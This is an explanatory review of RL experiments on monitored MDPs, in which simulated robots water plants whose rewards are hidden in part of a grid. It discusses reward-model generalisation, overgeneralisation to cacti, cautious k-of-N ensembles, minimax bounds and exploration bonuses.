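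With function approximation, the agent predicts rewards using a formula R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ, θ) instead of a table, where θ stands for adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network. Each reward the agent sees changes θ, which changes the predictions for all states with similar features. These may include states where the monitor never shows a reward.

### The plant-watering tasks

Mohammedalamen and Bowling test this with a simulated robot in a 10×10 grid with eight dry plants in random places. The robot can move in four directions, stay or water. It earns 1 for watering a plant that is fully or partly dry, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step, a random plant has a 5% chance of becoming drier. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

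They count more than 10²¹ states by treating the eight plants as distinguishable. If swapping two identical plants leaves the state unchanged, there are about 10¹⁷, still far too many for a table.

The robot sees an 11×11 window centred on itself. Each cell has six numbers, one each for the robot's location, the walls and the dryness of any plant, and three for the type of plant. One neural network predicts environment rewards from this window and learns only from steps with a visible reward. A second network uses the predicted rewards to estimate the Q-values of joint actions. Both have two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the grid, followed by two ordinary layers. Exploration is ε-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1.

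| Task | Where the agent can see rewards | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | anywhere, for a fee of 0.2 per request | eight plants |
| Half-room | left half only | four plants in each half |
| Plant-cactus | left half only | four plants in each half, and four cacti on the right |
| Botanical garden | left half only | four plants and four cacti in each half, and four unfamiliar plants on the right |

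Watering a cactus gives −1. In the last three tasks, the agent has no monitor action, and the monitor depends only on which half the agent is in.

### Learning in the binary task

The binary task is solvable, so it tests only whether a reward model still works when a network replaces the table. The model did work over 10 runs, in which the agent came close to the optimal return and soon stopped asking for monitoring.

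Mohammedalamen and Bowling also used the same kind of network to test the two simplest ways to handle ⊥, treating it as 0 and skipping the update. Both did worse. They report that the agent that treats ⊥ as 0 asked at every step, while the agent that skips updates asked only when watering. This is puzzling because the reverse happened in the 3×3 grids.

The scores fit the older pattern better. Asking at every step reduces the discounted return by 12.7 per episode. An episode offers about 21 useful waterings on average, so an agent that always asks could earn at most about 40% of the optimal return. Yet the best area under the training curve, which measures return over the whole of training, was 14.27 for treating ⊥ as 0, or 71% of the reward model's 20.00, and −0.91 for skipping updates. The paper may have swapped the two descriptions. Its tuning results for treating ⊥ as 0 also contain errors,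 since two of the 16 averages lie outside their confidence intervals. The reward model's lead is large enough to remain despite such errors.

### Learning in the half-room task

In the half-room task, the agent never saw a reward on the right, but it still learned to water the plants there. Over 10 runs, it earned about as much on the right as on the left. Its average squared prediction error was also nearly the same on both sides (1.004 times as large on the right).

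The agents without a reward model did worse. The agent that treats ⊥ as 0 watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water. The one that skips updates watered some plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling conclude that their agent is near-optimal in a task that is formally unsolvable. They compare its return with the optimal return only in the binary task, so their evidence here is that the agent does about equally well in both halves and predicts the hidden rewards accurately. This evidence is reasonable because the two halves have the same number of plants and the same rules.

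The robot's view makes this generalisation easy. The window is centred on the robot, so a dry plant in the robot's cell produces the same numbers at the same place in the input wherever the robot is. If the input had been a separate code for each of the 100 cells, the network would have been much less likely to treat a plant on the right like one on the left.

### Does this contradict the impossibility argument?

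An agent cannot infer rewards it can never observe. The agent that does well in the half-room task would fail in a world where watering plants on the right gives −1, because it would see nothing different and would water those plants just as often. It does well in the half-room task because the researchers gave plants the same needs everywhere.

Generalisation adds an assumption about how rewards are related, which rules out some of the possible worlds. Suppose a path has a grass tile and a mud tile on the left, and another of each on the right. The agent sees that the left grass tile gives 1 and the left mud tile gives −1, but it never sees the rewards of the right tiles. Each hidden reward is either 1 or −1, and the agent must step on one of the two right tiles in every episode.

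| Hidden grass | Hidden mud | Best hidden tile | Does reward depend only on type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | either | no |
| 1 | −1 | grass | yes |
| −1 | 1 | mud | no |
| −1 | −1 | either | no |

The agent can't tell these four worlds apart by observation. If it assumes that reward depends only on the type of tile, only the second world remains possible, and the task becomes solvable. Under this assumption, once the agent observes the reward of one tile, it can infer the reward of every other tile of that type.

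In the third world, the agent chooses grass and gets 2 less reward per episode than it would from mud. It is just as confident as it would be in the second world, and no amount of experience will correct the mistake. The assumption also doesn't cover types the agent has never seen. A strict rule about types would give no prediction for a hidden sand tile, but a neural network would still output a number.

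### How the agent came to water cacti

The plant-cactus task tests what the network predicts for an unseen type. The agent's input encodes type as three numbers, [1, 1, 0] for a plant, [0, 1, 1] for a cactus and [0, 0, 0] for bare floor. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants, despite their different codes.

A simpler model, which ignores dryness, shows how this can happen. It predicts the reward for watering as a constant plus a weighted sum of the three type numbers. The agent sees a reward of −0.2 for watering floor and 1 for watering a dry plant, so the constant is −0.2 and the first two weights add up to 1.2. If all the weights start at 0, gradient descent, the usual training method, makes the first two weights 0.6 each. The third weight stays at 0 because the third number is 0 for both floor and plants. The predicted reward for watering a cactus is then −0.2 + 0.6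 = 0.4, so watering it looks worthwhile.

Putting the whole 1.2 on the first weight would fit the visible rewards equally well and predict −0.2 for a cactus. Which solution the agent learns therefore depends on the training method.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this failure overgeneralisation. The first version of their paper, from 2025, describes it only in words, while the 2026 version defines a measure:

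(average squared error where the reward is hidden) / (average squared error where it is visible)

They interpret a ratio near 1 as good generalisation and a much higher ratio as overgeneralisation. The ratio was 1.004 in the half-room task and 2.05 × 10⁹ in the plant-cactus task.

The second figure mostly reflects how accurate the model is on the left. If the hidden error stays at 0.2 while the visible error falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, although the agent's mistake about cacti hasn't changed. The reported margin of error, 6.83 × 10¹³, is more than 30,000 times the ratio. A ratio of 1 can also mean that the model is equally bad in both halves. The hidden error alone would be more informative. Calculating either one requires knowing the hidden rewards, so a robot at work couldn't use them to detect its own mistakes.

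### A cautious agent

To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train 500 reward models on the visible rewards, each with different random starting weights. The models' predictions should agree where there is plenty of training data, but elsewhere they depend more on the starting weights and may differ. Mohammedalamen and Bowling estimate uncertainty as the variance of the 500 predictions, averaged over the states and actions with hidden rewards.

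The agent then plans with the lower predictions. The method, k-of-N, works as follows:

1. Draw N models from the ensemble.
2. Average the k lowest of their N predictions.
3. Repeat this T times with new models, and average the results.
4. Train the Q-network on this average instead of a single model's prediction.

The experiments use N = 10 and T = 50, which takes in all 500 models. The procedure approximates conditional value at risk, the average over the worst k/N share of possible outcomes. With k = 10 the agent uses the plain average of the ensemble, and with k = 1 it uses the lowest of every ten predictions.

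Suppose the predictions for watering an unfamiliar plant follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The agent then values watering at 0.5 with k = 10, about 0.13 with k = 5 and about −0.27 with k = 1. For a familiar dry plant, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02, even k = 1 gives 0.97. Lowering k therefore makes the agent more careful with the unfamiliar plant but hardly changes the value it gives to watering the familiar one.

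### What caution achieved in the botanical garden

The table shows the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs. The second column gives the prediction of the simple linear model above, after also fitting the −1 for cacti, which the agent can now see on the left. This column is not from the paper.

| Plant | Linear prediction | One model | k = 10 | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
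| familiar, left | 1 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| familiar, right | 1 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent with one reward model often waters [1, 0, 0] and almost never waters the other unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that [1, 0, 0] looks like a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. The linear model's predictions support the general idea, since they rank the unfamiliar plants in the same order as the agent's behaviour does.

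The most cautious agent (k = 1) waters [1, 0, 0] about a fifth as often as the agent with one model. But 85% of that drop comes from averaging the ensemble, without any caution (k = 10). The k = 10 results appear only in the paper's appendix, not in its main table. Moving from k = 10 to k = 1 reduces watering of [1, 0, 0] by 39% and of familiar plants by about 12%.

The effect of averaging is also less certain than it looks. With one model, the 95% confidence interval for [1, 0, 0] runs from 0.81 to 8.02, so the true average could be below the 1.23 for k = 10. The effect of caution is smaller but better established, because the intervals for k = 10 and k = 1 are narrow and don't overlap.

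These results are limited evidence about safety. The paper reports how often the agent waters unfamiliar plants, not whether watering harms them, so less watering isn't necessarily better. It also doesn't test the cautious agent in the plant-cactus task, where cacti are hidden and harmful. Caution may well help there, because the models have never learned what the third type number means in the cell the agent is watering, so their predictions could differ.

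### When all the models are wrong together

An ensemble detects an error only if its members disagree. If a plant on the right looks exactly like a familiar plant but dies when watered, all 500 models predict about 1. The variance is close to zero, so even the agent with k = 1 waters the plant. Training more models wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same visible plants.

Something similar can happen when the resemblance is only partial. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) introduced the combination of ensembles and k-of-N for tasks with visible rewards. In one test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and can either name it, earning 1 if correct, or ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training on digits, it sees pictures of clothing or letters.

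An agent with a single network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The most cautious agent, which planned for each picture separately with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures but only 68% of the letters. It failed to ask about letters that resembled digits, such as o, s, i and z. When the agent planned for all the letters at once, even the most cautious version asked for help with only 6% of them.

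Caution also depends on having enough data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, lowering k didn't make the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't learned that asking always earns a small reward, so they were also uncertain about that safe option.

Giving the reward model the robot's location as an extra input would not teach it that plants on the right are different, because the agent never sees a reward there. If the models used location heavily, they might disagree about every plant on the right, and the agent would lose the generalisation that made the half-room task easy.

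### Caution or the minimax rule?

The minimax rule assigns the lowest possible value to every reward that can never be observed, whatever the state looks like, whereas an ensemble lowers a prediction only to the extent that its members disagree. The table shows how each agent should treat something it can water only on the right.

| Hidden case | True reward | One model | Cautious ensemble | Minimax rule |
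|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks familiar, harmless | 1 | waters | waters | avoids |
| looks unfamiliar, harmless | 1 | unpredictable | probably avoids | avoids |
| looks unfamiliar, harmful | −1 | unpredictable | probably avoids | avoids |
| looks familiar, harmful | −1 | waters | waters | avoids |

In the half-room task, a minimax agent would stay on the left and forgo all the reward from the four plants on the right. But its return has a guaranteed minimum if the lower bound is correct, as Kazemipour and colleagues show. The ensemble has no such guarantee about the real world. *Learning to Be Cautious* proves that k-of-N finds a nearly optimal policy, but only for the range of rewards that are plausible under the ensemble. If every model is wrong about a cactus, the policy can meet this guarantee and still water the cactus. The proof also assumes that transitions are known and that each policy's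 value is calculated exactly, whereas the Mon-MDP version estimates Q-values with a neural network.

The two methods share a weakness in how they combine hidden rewards. As printed, the Mon-MDP algorithm picks the lowest predictions separately for each state, so it can assign low rewards to two plants even if no single model predicts low rewards for both. The original version ranks whole reward models by how well the current policy does under each, which preserves the relationships between rewards in different states.

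A third approach is to state the assumption about similarity explicitly. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a fixed policy whose reward can be arbitrarily low. They assume rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that the rewards for two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. If inputs also arrive independently from a fixed distribution, their algorithm's average loss per round goes to zero.

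The same assumption could improve the minimax rule. With L = 2, a hidden input at distance 0.1 from one that earned 1 must earn at least 0.8, while one at distance 3 could earn as little as −5. The agent could use these bounds in place of a single r_min. It would water familiar-looking plants on the right and avoid strange ones, and its worst-case guarantee would hold as long as L was correct. A harmful plant that looks familiar would break the assumption, but the designer would at least know that the agent relied on it. Nobody appears to have tested this in a Mon-MDP.

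### Exploring without visit counts

An agent that can generalise rewards still has to explore to find them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use ε-greedy exploration and note that extra exploration brought little benefit because their tasks are easy to explore. A task with the Level-Up monitor and a camera image as its state would be much harder to explore. Directed-E² and Monitored MBIE-EB would work poorly there because both rely on visit counts.

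Theory offers a replacement in one special case. As *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains in a review of earlier work, methods for linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, use confidence sets over features instead of counts. A typical bonus is

β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here φ is the list of features for a state and action, the sum runs over past experience, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus becomes β/√(N + λ), almost the same as in MBIE-EB. If the features are tile types, 100 visits to grass tiles reduce the bonus for all grass tiles to about β/10. According to the same review, methods for more general function approximation are not as computationally efficient.

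For a Mon-MDP, the sum for environment rewards should include only steps on which the agent saw the reward. Once the agent had seen enough grass rewards elsewhere, it would stop looking for the reward of a grass tile where the reward is hidden. This could save many of the repeated visits that Monitored MBIE-EB makes to state-action pairs whose rewards can never be observed. But the agent would also have little reason to check the one grass tile whose reward differs from the rest, even if it could see that reward by accepting a penalty for monitoring.

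Neural networks need other substitutes. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble's prediction errors as a bonus on the value of each action. In a test with no visible rewards, this method, VBE, covered the whole Deepsea grid at every size tested. Bootstrapped DQN, an older ensemble method, did so at sizes 30 and 35 but not at larger sizes. Random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where it predicts a fixed random network's output poorly, didn't cover the grid. VBE's result is encouraging for Mon-MDPs because the agent explored without rewards. However, the test used a separate feature for each state, so it doesn't show how well VBE generalises across states. Covering the grid also isn't enough if the agent must ask, or press a button, before it can see a reward.

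Bonuses for surprise have a different problem, in that they attract agents to noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines this in an agent that earns −log₂ q for an observation to which it had given probability q. The reward fades if the observation is always the same, because the agent learns to predict it, but if each observation is one of four equally likely symbols, the agent keeps earning about 2 bits per step forever.

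A monitor can itself be a source of noise. If it answers each request with probability 1/2, seeing whether the response is a number or ⊥ gives the agent about 1 bit of information each time, even after it knows the reward exactly. The agent could keep asking about the same plant and neglect others whose rewards it has never seen. A useful bonus for Mon-MDPs would have to measure what the agent can still learn about the environment reward, as the KL-UCB term is meant to do in the tabular case.

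Performance also declined late in training. In the binary task, the agent's return fell after about 6 million steps, and the agent began asking for monitoring again. In the half-room task, returns fell in both halves after 5 to 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

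In the binary task, the cause could also be the data the reward model learns from. Once the agent has learned to stop asking to see rewards, it sees them only when a random action includes a request, on about 5% of steps when ε is 0.1. If its memory holds only the latest million steps, the reward model has to keep learning from a small and unusual sample. This wouldn't explain the result in the half-room task, where the agent keeps seeing rewards on the left.
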